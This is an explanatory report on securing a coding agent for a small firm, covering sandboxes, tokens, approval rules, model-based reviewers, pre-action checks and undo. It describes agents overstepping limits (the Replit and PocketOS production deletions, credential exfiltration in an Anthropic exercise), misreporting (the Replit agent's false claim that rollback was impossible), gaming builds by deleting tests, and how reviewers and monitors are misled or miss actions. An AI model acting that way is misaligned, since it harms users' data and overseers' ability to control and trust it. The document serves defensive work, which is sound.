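Moving passwords into the operating system's keychain, as OpenAI does for Codex logins, keeps them out of plain files but doesn't reduce what the agent can do through a tool that is already signed in. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower rights for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own credentials. Docker's sandboxes also keep secrets on the host, although one optional setting sends the real token into the sandbox.

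### When the user delivers the attack

In a February 2026 exercise, Anthropic tested what happens when a harmful request comes from the person the agent is supposed to obey. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic, the prompt arrived ready to paste, in an email asking for help, and included the theft among ordinary setup steps.

The runs tested one prompt in one scenario, so they are weak evidence about other prompts or models, and they don't measure how many employees would fall for such an email. If the runs were independent, they are consistent with a true rate of about 80% to nearly 100% for that prompt. They do show that a model that scores well against hidden instructions can fail almost every time when the instruction comes from its user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script.

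Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have worked. It doesn't report repeating the test with those limits in place, so no measurement supports this conclusion. The argument is still good, because a firewall that blocks an unknown address does so regardless of who made the request or why. But the argument depends on two conditions that the exercise did not test.

The allowlist protects the file only if it blocks the address in the prompt. If the prompt had named a site that the company already used, a simple list of hosts might have let the file through, as it did in Cowork. The user must also be unable to lift the limit, since someone who has just pasted a stranger's prompt may well click "allow" when the sandbox blocks the request. In deployment C the developer controls every limit on her agent, so the same email could lead her to switch them off. Keeping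 the credentials off the machine avoids both problems, because the agent then has no file to send.

### The allowlist and tokens for the build-repair agent

If the firm keeps its code on GitHub and downloads public JavaScript libraries, the agent needs two tokens. It should not share them with any person or other agent.

| Token | What it permits | What it must not permit |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Reading issues and build logs, sending changes to branches that start with "agent/", opening a pull request | Changing the main branch, deleting branches, reaching other repositories, changing build-server settings |
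| Staging | Deploying one branch to staging | Reaching production, reading stored passwords, deleting the staging database |

The agent needs no token for the library registry, because anyone can download public libraries. Without a token, it also can't publish a library through the firm's account.

GitHub and the staging system enforce these permissions themselves, so the permissions apply equally in A, B and C, even if the sandbox fails. The branch limit should be set in GitHub's branch rules, because the agent's provider may not enforce it. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, Anthropic's proxy blocks branch deletions but doesn't limit which branches the agent can update. Both tokens should expire, perhaps monthly, and a named person should get a reminder a few days before.

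The network side differs much more between the deployments.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed addresses | registry.npmjs.org, MCP servers for GitHub and staging | registry.npmjs.org, GitHub, staging, Anthropic | registry.npmjs.org, GitHub, staging, model provider |
| Who enforces the list | Anthropic | Firm, with its firewall | Developer, with the harness's proxy or a firewall around the virtual machine |
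| Web search and fetch | Same list applies | Separate setting, or off | Depends on the harness |
| Where the tokens are | Anthropic's vault | A credential proxy that the firm runs | The laptop's keychain, behind a proxy |
| Route to staging | Tunnel | Firm's network | Firm's network |

In A, the sandbox can use an attached GitHub repository even if GitHub isn't on the allowlist. Anthropic's option for preinstalling packages requires the full 36-host preset, so the firm should leave it off and let the build fetch libraries from the one registry. If the firm can't get access to the tunnel preview, it has to give the deployment tool a public address with a login or have a person start the deployment.

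B needs the most work because commands on the firm's server send their requests through the firm's own network, where a proxy at Anthropic's network boundary cannot add a token to them. The firm has to run its own credential proxy or pay a sandbox company such as Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials at the boundary, according to Anthropic. At least one key usually stays readable, because the worker has to identify itself to the provider. In its equivalent set-up, OpenAI limits the damage such a key could do by issuing one that can only connect an environment.

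B and C both have to allow traffic to the provider's address, the kind of allowlist entry that failed in Cowork. A firewall that filters only by host name can't distinguish a call to the model from another use of the same service. The firm can reduce the exposure by letting only the worker or the harness use that address, either by setting a rule for each program or by running the agent's commands in a separate container. It should still assume that any file the agent can read might be sent out through that address, which is another reason to keep customer documents off the machine.

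For C, the developer should create the two narrow tokens and sign in to nothing else inside the virtual machine. If staging is on the office network, Codex's proxy will block it by default, even when its name is on the list. OpenAI says she can allow its exact IP address. She should avoid the broader setting that opens private networks, since it would also let the agent reach her colleagues' machines.

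The firm can test the tokens in a few minutes, using a spare repository with the same rules. Someone uses the agent's GitHub token to try to change the main branch, delete a test branch and open a repository that the token shouldn't cover. GitHub should reject all three attempts. If any attempt succeeds, the agent could do the same, and a sandbox or allowlist that lets the agent work with GitHub wouldn't reliably stop it.

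## Setting approvals and automated checks

Even with narrow tokens and a short allowlist, the build-repair agent can do harm within its own job. It can delete a failing test so the build passes, or deploy a change that wipes the data on staging. To prevent this, the firm needs a fixed rule, a person or a second model to check each action before the agent takes it.

### What each kind of check can judge

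A fixed rule checks each request against a written list, and the same request always gets the same answer. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes such rules for files in Codex. The operator marks each path "read", "write" or "deny". A more specific entry overrides a broader one, and "deny" takes precedence if two entries are equally specific. The firm can therefore let the agent write anywhere in the repository except in the file that holds passwords, and no text in an issue can change that restriction.

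The safety of an approval rule depends on how it is worded. OpenAI lets its staff's agents view pull requests outside the sandbox without asking for approval, which is safe because the permitted commands do nothing else. But *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command that starts with "python", which covers almost anything an agent could do.

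A person can judge things that no list covers, such as whether a colleague still needs an old branch, but people get tired and aren't always awake. A model-based reviewer can run at any hour and can take into account that "clean up the old branches" may not include the shared ones. However, it makes mistakes, and a clever request can mislead it.

These checks are usually based only on the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a standard way to clear old build files and build again. Agents that repair builds routinely run commands like this. In one project it removes files that the next build will recreate, but in another with a different build script, it deletes the source code and the repository's history.

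### Approval fatigue

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. Most requests are harmless, and if 97 in 100 were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, so these rates don't measure how often people approve something they should refuse. Measuring that requires slipping in a request known to be dangerous.

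Anthropic had a research vendor measure how often people refuse dangerous commands at approval prompts. Partway through a coding session with each of 1,053 paid testers, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's model-based reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

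The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer guarding her own database might catch more dangerous commands. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The fall in the catch rate during a session fits approval fatigue, but it could also arise because testers who click without reading get through more prompts. Even if careful engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

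People seem to review requests more carefully when they are rarer and larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections must be about design rather than safety, but they show that users read those plans.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, though this doesn't show that harmful actions fell by the same amount. Without some remedy, many users stop reviewing actions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

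### How model-based reviewers perform

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which reading files and editing inside the project folder need no review. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent's reasoning nor an instruction hidden in a build log could influence the decision. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

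Anthropic claims that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The figure comes from a test on only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test included only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

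Other tests give very different results.

| Test of auto mode | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | A vendor for Anthropic | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Missed 7% |
| Tasks with an unclear target or scope | Ji and colleagues | Missed 81% |
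| Harm hidden in a project's own tools | Wu and colleagues | 63% of tasks ended in harm |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. It says its figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two figures come from such different work. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. The classifier still missed 70% of the harmful actions it did check. Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since that test in April 2026, so the miss rate may be lower now, but vague requests such as "Fix the build and put it on staging" are common.

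Wu and colleagues hid the harm inside scripts and programs that the user had asked the agent to run. Without any approval, 72% of the tasks ended in harm, so auto mode reduced harm only slightly. They ran auto mode with a classifier model from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's, which may have changed the result. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container without a network, gives a model a report of what changed, and then keeps or reverses the change. It cut harmful outcomes to 8% and blocked only 1% of harmless commands in matched tasks. Without the report, the same model blocked 62% of those harmless commands. Wu and colleagues designed both the system and the benchmark, and they did not test an attacker who delays the harm until after the check. Still, checking a command's effects makes sense for builds, where the command's text reveals little.

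Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the sessions.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer of the same name only decides on requests to cross the sandbox's boundary and doesn't change the boundary itself. The sandbox limits the harm from anything the reviewer doesn't see. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager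 actions in an artificial test set, but OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead it.

The prompt-injection rates for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100, mostly measure the model's own resistance rather than a reviewer's. In a newer test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch, although Anthropic presents this as a result for auto mode. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review lowered the rate from 19% with full access to 6%. The attacks were tuned against Opus 4.7 and did not adapt to the models under test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

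### Twenty overeager actions

Suppose the build-repair agent attempts 20 overeager actions over some months, and a reviewer has an 83% chance of catching each one. The expected number of misses is 20 × 0.17, or 3.4. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the reviewer catches all 20 is 0.83²⁰, or about 2.4%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 98%. Raising the catch rate to 89% lowers the expected number of misses to 2.2 and the chance of at least one miss to 90%.

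The outcomes may well not be independent. If the same test fails every week and the agent tries the same shortcut each time, the reviewer may make the same decision each time. In the extreme case it catches all 20 or misses all 20, so the chance of at least one miss is only 17%, though the average is still 3.4 misses. An outsider who keeps rewording an issue until something works raises the chance of a miss, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Auto mode limits this somewhat by stopping to ask the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or by ending the run if there is nobody to ask.

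The firm also can't estimate what a model and a person would catch together by multiplying their catch rates, because dangerous commands that the model misses apparently look harmless to people too. In the test with paid testers, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and people refused only six of them, or 5%. If people and auto mode had failed independently, people would have refused about 16.

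An agent would also have to take far more than 20 actions to produce 20 overeager ones, and no published figure shows how often an agent like this one does so. The calculation mainly helps in deciding what an automated reviewer may guard. Three misses a year are tolerable if each means an hour of rework, but even one is too many if it deletes production data. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

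### Pre-action authorisation

With pre-action authorisation, a program outside the model checks every tool call against a written policy before the call runs. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes an open standard for this. Each agent gets a signed "passport" that lists what it may do and within what limits. The harness pauses before each call while the program compares the details with the passport, allows or refuses the call, and signs a record of the decision. If an agent with a $100 limit tries to charge $500, the program refuses, whatever reasons the agent gives. If the harness can't reach the program, the call fails too. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, not counting the time to reach them.

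Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, and nobody won the $5,000 prize. But the strictest policy allowed no capabilities and set a limit of $0, so it would have refused honest transfers too. The contest therefore shows that the program enforces a refusal even after the model has been fooled, but not that a policy loose enough for daily use would stop the same attackers. Contestants also chose which policy level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that runs the system.

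The method works best for tools with a narrow purpose. A program can easily check that a deployment goes to staging and that the branch name starts with "agent/", but it can't determine from the command "make test" what the test will do. It also checks each call separately, so several small payments could add up to an amount it would have refused as a single payment. Uchibeke's standard includes asking a person as a possible decision, but his reference version doesn't yet implement it. The 40-person firm doesn't need the whole standard, because a few checks inside its deployment tool would do the same job for staging.

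### Who can loosen the rules

An approval rule does little if the user it restricts can turn it off. Codex gives administrators more control than the other products covered here. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't override. A command rule in the requirements can forbid a command or require approval for it, but can't allow it. If several rules apply, the strictest one takes effect.

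If the firm sets these requirements in OpenAI's online service, Codex can still start without them. This happens when it has no valid saved copy and fails to download a new one. A requirements file on the laptop avoids the download, though a developer with administrator rights could presumably edit it. On Windows, a requirement that hides certain files applies to Codex's file tools but not to the shell commands Codex runs.

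In Claude Code, administrators can set the starting mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Auto mode should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside. The user can still run such a command herself or switch to another mode.

Claude Managed Agents has no such organisation-wide setting, so anyone who can deploy the agent can loosen its rules. Having a second person review each configuration change helps only if nobody can skip the review, so the firm should give the deployment key only to its release system.

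The people who wrote a repository might also try to change the rules, because a project's settings can include commands that the harness runs automatically. Users must therefore consent before these settings take effect, as Claude Code has required since Anthropic fixed the three flaws described earlier. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like an incoming request from the internet.

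Agreeing to open a project shouldn't mean agreeing to weaker approvals. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a repository can't switch a user into auto mode or the mode that skips checks. If the repository's settings specify auto mode, Claude Code ignores them and uses its built-in default instead of the user's own choice. That default is now auto mode on every plan, so developers who prefer manual approval should check which mode a new session starts in.

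### OpenClaw's approval default

OpenClaw runs host commands without approval because its maintainers assume a single trusted operator, who has presumably asked for the work. Waiting for approval of every command would also make the agent of little use to the many people who send it instructions by chat while away from the computer. The figures on approval fatigue support the maintainers' choice too, since prompts may mostly provide false comfort if people refuse only about one dangerous command in seven. The maintainers describe OpenClaw's optional approvals as guardrails for the operator's intentions and recommend sandboxing where a strong boundary is needed.

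OpenClaw's sandbox is also off by default. Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's approval prompts after adding a sandbox that limited what commands could do without approval, whereas a new OpenClaw user has neither the prompts nor the sandbox. Trusting the operator also doesn't protect against text from strangers that the agent reads. OpenClaw's maintainers assume that somebody can manipulate the model, but their defaults leave the operator to limit the damage, and a new operator may not know to do this.

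The default is defensible on a spare machine with no valuable files or logins, but not on the developer's laptop in deployment C. Turning on approvals alone would be a weak fix. She should turn on the sandbox first, then require approval for the few commands that must run outside it.

### Rules for the build-repair agent

The agent works overnight, so any action that needs approval waits until morning. The firm should reserve approval for changes that a person can judge better than a rule can.

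| Action | Decision | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read issues, logs and code; edit and test inside the sandbox | Runs freely | Sandbox |
| Download a library from the approved registry | Runs freely | Egress allowlist |
| Send changes to an "agent/" branch and open a pull request | Runs freely | GitHub's branch rules |
| Deploy an "agent/" branch whose tests pass | Runs freely, unless it changes a protected file | Deployment tool |
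| Deploy a branch that changes tests, build scripts, the list of libraries or the database's structure | Needs approval | Deployment tool, then a developer |
| Contact a new address or use a new tool | Needs approval, outside the session | The person who maintains the configuration |
| Merge into the main branch, delete branches or reach production | Forbidden | Token permissions and GitHub's branch rules |
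| Run commands outside the sandbox or change its own rules | Forbidden | Sandbox, and settings the agent can't write to |

The decisions are the same in all three deployments, and they depend partly on how easily the firm can reverse each action. In deployment C, the developer controls the last row unless the firm manages her laptop. The deployment tool should run on a machine that the agent can't change, and it should itself compare the branch with the main code instead of relying on the agent's description.

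This keeps the number of approvals low. Suppose the agent repairs ten builds a week and runs 40 commands for each. Approving every command would mean 400 prompts. If three of the ten repairs touch a protected file, the developer has three changes to read, each with its full list of edits. A model-based reviewer can flag a test that the agent has rewritten so it no longer checks anything, which a rule about deleted files would miss.

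The firm can also test its approver, as Anthropic's vendor did. Every few months, someone can submit a harmless branch that quietly removes an important test and see whether the developer on duty refuses it. If she approves it, the firm should look at how many requests she gets and what they show her before asking her to be more careful.

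## Preparing to undo what an agent does

Some harmful actions will get past every check, so the firm must also plan how to repair the damage. The approval rules for the build-repair agent assume that a bad deployment to staging is easy to reverse. Somebody has to check this before the agent starts, because most ways of undoing an action depend on something the firm did earlier, such as saving a copy.

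### Three classes of action

An agent's actions fall into three classes, according to what the firm can do afterwards. The firm can undo some by restoring a saved copy, such as the earlier version of a file the agent overwrote. Others are compensable, which means that another action can offset their effect but not erase them. A refund offsets a wrong charge, though the customer may have been short of money in the meantime. The rest are irreversible. If the agent publishes a customer's address, the firm can delete the page, but some people may already have read it.

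Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a scale with two more levels, one for actions that change nothing and one for damage that is hard to recover from because the repair needs another person or has no predictable cost. They also warn that an action's level does not measure its harm. An outage that the firm can fully repair may harm it more than an email it can't take back.

The same command can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, used to give customers 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a storage volume if they had requested it in the web dashboard. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that deletions requested through Railway's API took effect at once and customers couldn't undo them. Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone also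 depends on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a plain form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. The unsaved text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

A leak's class depends on what the agent disclosed. If the build-repair agent publishes the staging password, the firm can replace it, which makes the leaked one useless. That leak is compensable, provided nobody used the password before it was replaced. The firm has no comparable remedy if the agent publishes a customer's contract.

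### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API, and judged 0.8% of them (about 8,000) irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude classified each call separately, with little information about the systems behind it, so it usually couldn't know whether a customer kept backups or whether an email was only a test. Agents that make many calls also count for more in such a sample, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents edit files repeatedly. An agent that answers customers' emails would presumably have a much higher share of calls that can't be undone.

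If the build-repair agent runs 400 commands a week and only 0.8% of them are irreversible, it still runs about three irreversible commands a week.

Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of calls and got a very different result. Their registry covers 536 tools that agents can use through MCP. Of the 203 that can change something, 115, or 57%, are labeled irreversible. The two figures are compatible because agents spend most of their calls on reading and editing, while a tool that can publish a message counts once in the registry however rarely anyone uses it. The labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo than their labels indicated. Given this much disagreement, the firm should classify its build-repair agent's actions by hand, which is practical because there are only a few kinds.

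### What undo requires

To undo an action, the firm needs a complete record of the earlier state, made before the action and stored where the agent can't alter it. In deployment C, a backup drive plugged into the developer's laptop doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a backup service she is signed in to, because an agent without a sandbox can erase the backups in either place.

The firm must also have restored from the copy at least once, because the copy may lack a table, or the only person with the key to it may be away. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as fully restorable only if whoever has to restore the earlier state can do so without waiting for help.

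An agent's effects on other systems have to be reversed separately. If the firm restores yesterday's order database, the payment company still has today's charges, and the warehouse may already have packed the goods. The firm has to know which outside systems an action changes and how to undo the change in each.

Somebody must also discover the damage before the good copies expire. Suppose the firm keeps 14 daily backups, and on 1 March the agent deploys a change that slowly corrupts customer records. If the firm notices on 20 March, every backup it still has contains the error. Keeping one backup a month for a year would solve this and costs little. Even obvious damage can become permanent if the recovery period is short. With a 48-hour limit, a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

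### Undo and damage confinement in GoEX

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for building undo into the software that runs a language model's actions. They argue that people find it much easier to judge the result of code than to judge the code before it runs. So their system lets the model act first, and a person then keeps or reverses the outcome. When an action can't be reversed, they fall back on what they call damage confinement, limiting the model's access so that the worst case is tolerable. For example, an assistant might be allowed to read email but not send it.

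For each call to an outside service, GoEX looks in a table for the call that reverses it. If the table has no entry, GoEX prompts the model to write one and records afterwards whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new call. That is reasonable for a chat message but too risky for a production database, so they also let developers add reversals they have tested to the table.

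To undo changes to files and databases, GoEX can either have the model write a reversal, which GoEX tests in a container, or use the undo functions that Git and most databases already have. The built-in functions are slower but come with guarantees. *GoEX* describes a working prototype and gives no recovery rates.

### Five ways to recover

A snapshot records a disk or database as it was at one moment. The storage system usually keeps the existing blocks of data, writes later changes to new blocks, and returns to the old blocks if somebody restores the snapshot. Because the system doesn't copy everything, a snapshot takes so little time that the firm can make one before every deployment. However, many systems keep snapshots on the same storage as the original, so one deletion can destroy both.

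Restoring a snapshot also discards any good work done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that an agent had edited. In all eight cases where a colleague had made a later edit, restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work. They also tried a merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one. In the four cases where the agent and the colleague had changed different paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. In the other four, both had changed the same line, and the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

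Version control allows this kind of selective repair for code. The agent saves its changes as commits (recorded sets of edits) on its own branch. If the changes are bad, the developer discards the branch or, if somebody has already merged it, makes a new commit that reverses the agent's. She should name the commit to reverse, because the latest one may not be the agent's. When Waghmare and Sufi used Git to go back one step after a colleague had added a commit, Git removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. Git can restore only committed files, so it can't bring back a database.

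Database branches give the agent a copy of the database to work on. Suppose a repair needs a new column in the staging database:

1. The deployment tool creates a branch, which shares unchanged data with the original and so takes up little space.
2. The agent adds the column on the branch and runs the tests there.
3. A developer compares the branch with the original.
4. If the change is wrong, the tool deletes the branch. If it is right, the tool takes a snapshot of the original and makes the same change to it.

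A branch of a production database would still contain real customer data, so this method protects against deletion but not against theft.

A database transaction can also undo one small change. The database holds the change until somebody commits it, and a rollback can cancel it only before then. Keeping a transaction open while a person decides whether to commit can make other users wait, so GoEX also offers reversals written by a model.

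With delayed execution, the system hides the data at first and deletes it only when a waiting period ends. The operator can cancel the deletion before then. A mail system can similarly hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. Delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice a mistake in time and the agent lacks permission to skip the wait.

Compensating transactions are used to undo jobs that involve several systems. Database researchers described the method in 1987 under the name "saga". *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long job into small transactions and gives each one an operation that reverses its effects. Suppose an agent handles an order by reserving the goods, charging the card and booking a courier. If the booking fails, the program undoes the completed steps in reverse order, refunding the card and then releasing the goods.

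The reversal may be incomplete. *NaSh* (2025), which proposes that services offer an undo function for each call, notes that some services could reverse a call only for a limited time, and that others could reverse the action but not the payment. If a job uses several services, the firm can undo the whole job only until the earliest deadline. For example, if a courier accepts cancellations until six o'clock, the firm has until six, even if the payment company allows refunds for months. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that undoing actions is also harder when several agents work at once, because one agent may have built on a change that another is about to reverse.

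### Newer systems and what anyone has measured

Several research systems apply these methods to agents, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM (2025) works out the compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS (2026) saves a checkpoint before each limited group of actions, and a separate undo agent can then work back through the list of actions taken. POLAR itself produces the recovery steps before the action, so that a person can read them before approving it.

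*Robust Agent Compensation* criticises SagaLLM for relying on a model to find both the compensating operation and the details it needs. This is a serious weakness because the model may already be confused when the job fails. A refund for the wrong amount, for example, would add a second error. A small firm's agent takes few outside actions, so a developer can write and test the reversals in advance.

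Few studies measure how often recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works expose any rollback mechanism. Waghmare and Sufi measured recovery in six tools for Git and the SQLite database. Undoing an ordinary commit or removing a newly created table worked in every run. Undoing a commit made in the middle of a merge lost Git's record that the merge was unfinished. When another user had added a row to the new table, removing the table destroyed that row, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

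They chose scenarios to probe particular claims and ran each one with only two small sets of invented data, so the results show ways undo can fail but not how often it fails in ordinary use. The Information reported that Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, was testing an "undo" button for malfunctioning agents.

### What a sandbox snapshot leaves out

A managed service can discard a sandbox or return it to an earlier state, but doing so affects only the files and processes inside the sandbox. Suppose the build-repair agent runs in deployment A, and the provider has a snapshot from 2:10 a.m. At 2:15 the agent pushes a branch to GitHub, and at 2:20 it deploys a version that wipes a table on staging. If somebody restores the sandbox to 2:10, the branch is still on GitHub and the table is still empty. The provider has no copy of the staging database, and a sandbox snapshot would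 be no more help if the firm ran the sandbox itself.

Restoring an earlier state can cause new damage. If the harness restores the agent's history along with its files, the model no longer receives a record of the deployment at 2:20 and may deploy again. A second deployment is probably harmless, unlike a second payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems that address this problem. ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the restored state. After a restore, the agent must either reuse the logged result or start an explicitly separate run. Planarian takes snapshots of local files and records a compensating action for each change to a remote system. According to the paper, none of the recovery systems it compares removes the need to reconcile what outside services have already done.

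The firm should therefore check the outside systems before it restores a session. It can list every deployment, message and payment since the snapshot and deal with each one separately.

### How much a backup schedule can lose

Suppose the firm's product runs an online shop that takes 200 orders an hour, day and night, and the firm backs up the database every midnight. An agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., 23 hours after the last backup, so the firm loses 23 × 200, or 4,600 orders. If it had copied changes to separate storage every five minutes, it would have lost at most 200 × 5/60, or about 17 orders.

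The five-minute copy has to keep a history of changes so that the firm can restore the midnight backup and then reapply the changes made between midnight and the deletion. A copy that only mirrored the current database would lose the same data within five minutes.

Copying data more often does not make a restore faster. If a restore closes the shop for four hours, the shop misses about 800 orders however often it copies its data. A firm that already copies changes every five minutes will probably save more orders by practising the restore than by copying every minute.

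Subtle damage is harder to undo. Suppose the agent gives 50 products the wrong price, and the shop takes 2,000 genuine orders in the ten hours before anybody notices. Restoring the whole database would erase those orders, so the firm should instead take the old prices from the backup and correct only the 50 products. Waghmare and Sufi tested a cautious version of this, which restores the old value only if the record still contains the value the agent wrote. It repaired the agent's change and left edits to other records alone. If somebody had since changed the same record, it did nothing, and a person had to decide what to do.

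### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs applications. On 18 July 2025 he reported that the agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when he had forbidden all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database.

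Replit kept the earlier versions of the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent gave him the false information and that he recovered the data manually. The accounts differ on the method, but in both he recovered the data despite what he had been told.

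An agent's statement about whether its damage is reversible is poor evidence, because the model generates it like any other text and may have no information about the backups. The firm should check the backup system directly before giving up on data or rebuilding it by hand.

According to Replit's description, quoted by The Stack, a rollback on Replit reverses the user's edits as well as the agent's, along with database changes and the conversation with the AI. Before rolling back, users should save any good work done after the restore point.

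Lemkin blamed Replit and asked how anyone could use it in production if it ignored orders. Masad accepted the blame, saying the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he also said Replit had backups users could restore with one click, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most, because it works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

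### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the Cursor code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging system when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway storage volume that held the production database. Crane, the company's founder, gives its side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

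Nobody had given the agent a login for this, but it found a Railway token in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains, although it gave access to everything in the company's account. The same could happen in deployment C.

Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane says they were in the same volume as the database and were deleted with it, and he cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Both accounts could be accurate, given what each side could see. The difference hardly mattered to PocketOS that weekend, because it couldn't reach the other copies, and after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

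The newest backup PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping these customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them because restoring the database had no effect on Stripe. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

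On Monday 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete, and Railway says the customer has all its data again. By then PocketOS had been working from the old backup for some time, so somebody presumably had to merge the recovered database with the bookings entered in the meantime.

Crane blamed Cursor because its advertised protections and written rules hadn't stopped the agent. He also blamed Railway for deleting a production volume without asking for confirmation, for where it kept the backups and for tokens with unlimited rights. He said little about his own company's choices, although it had kept its data and all its recent backups with one supplier.

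Railway replied that its API had carried out a valid request, as it would for any script, and that the agent had used an old route that bypassed the protections in the dashboard. It said narrower tokens had existed, but conceded that its set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays deleting backups.

Crane published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession doesn't explain much, because a model asked why it broke a rule will produce a plausible answer whatever the cause. The token and the missing delay explain how the loss happened, and the firm can check its own systems for both.

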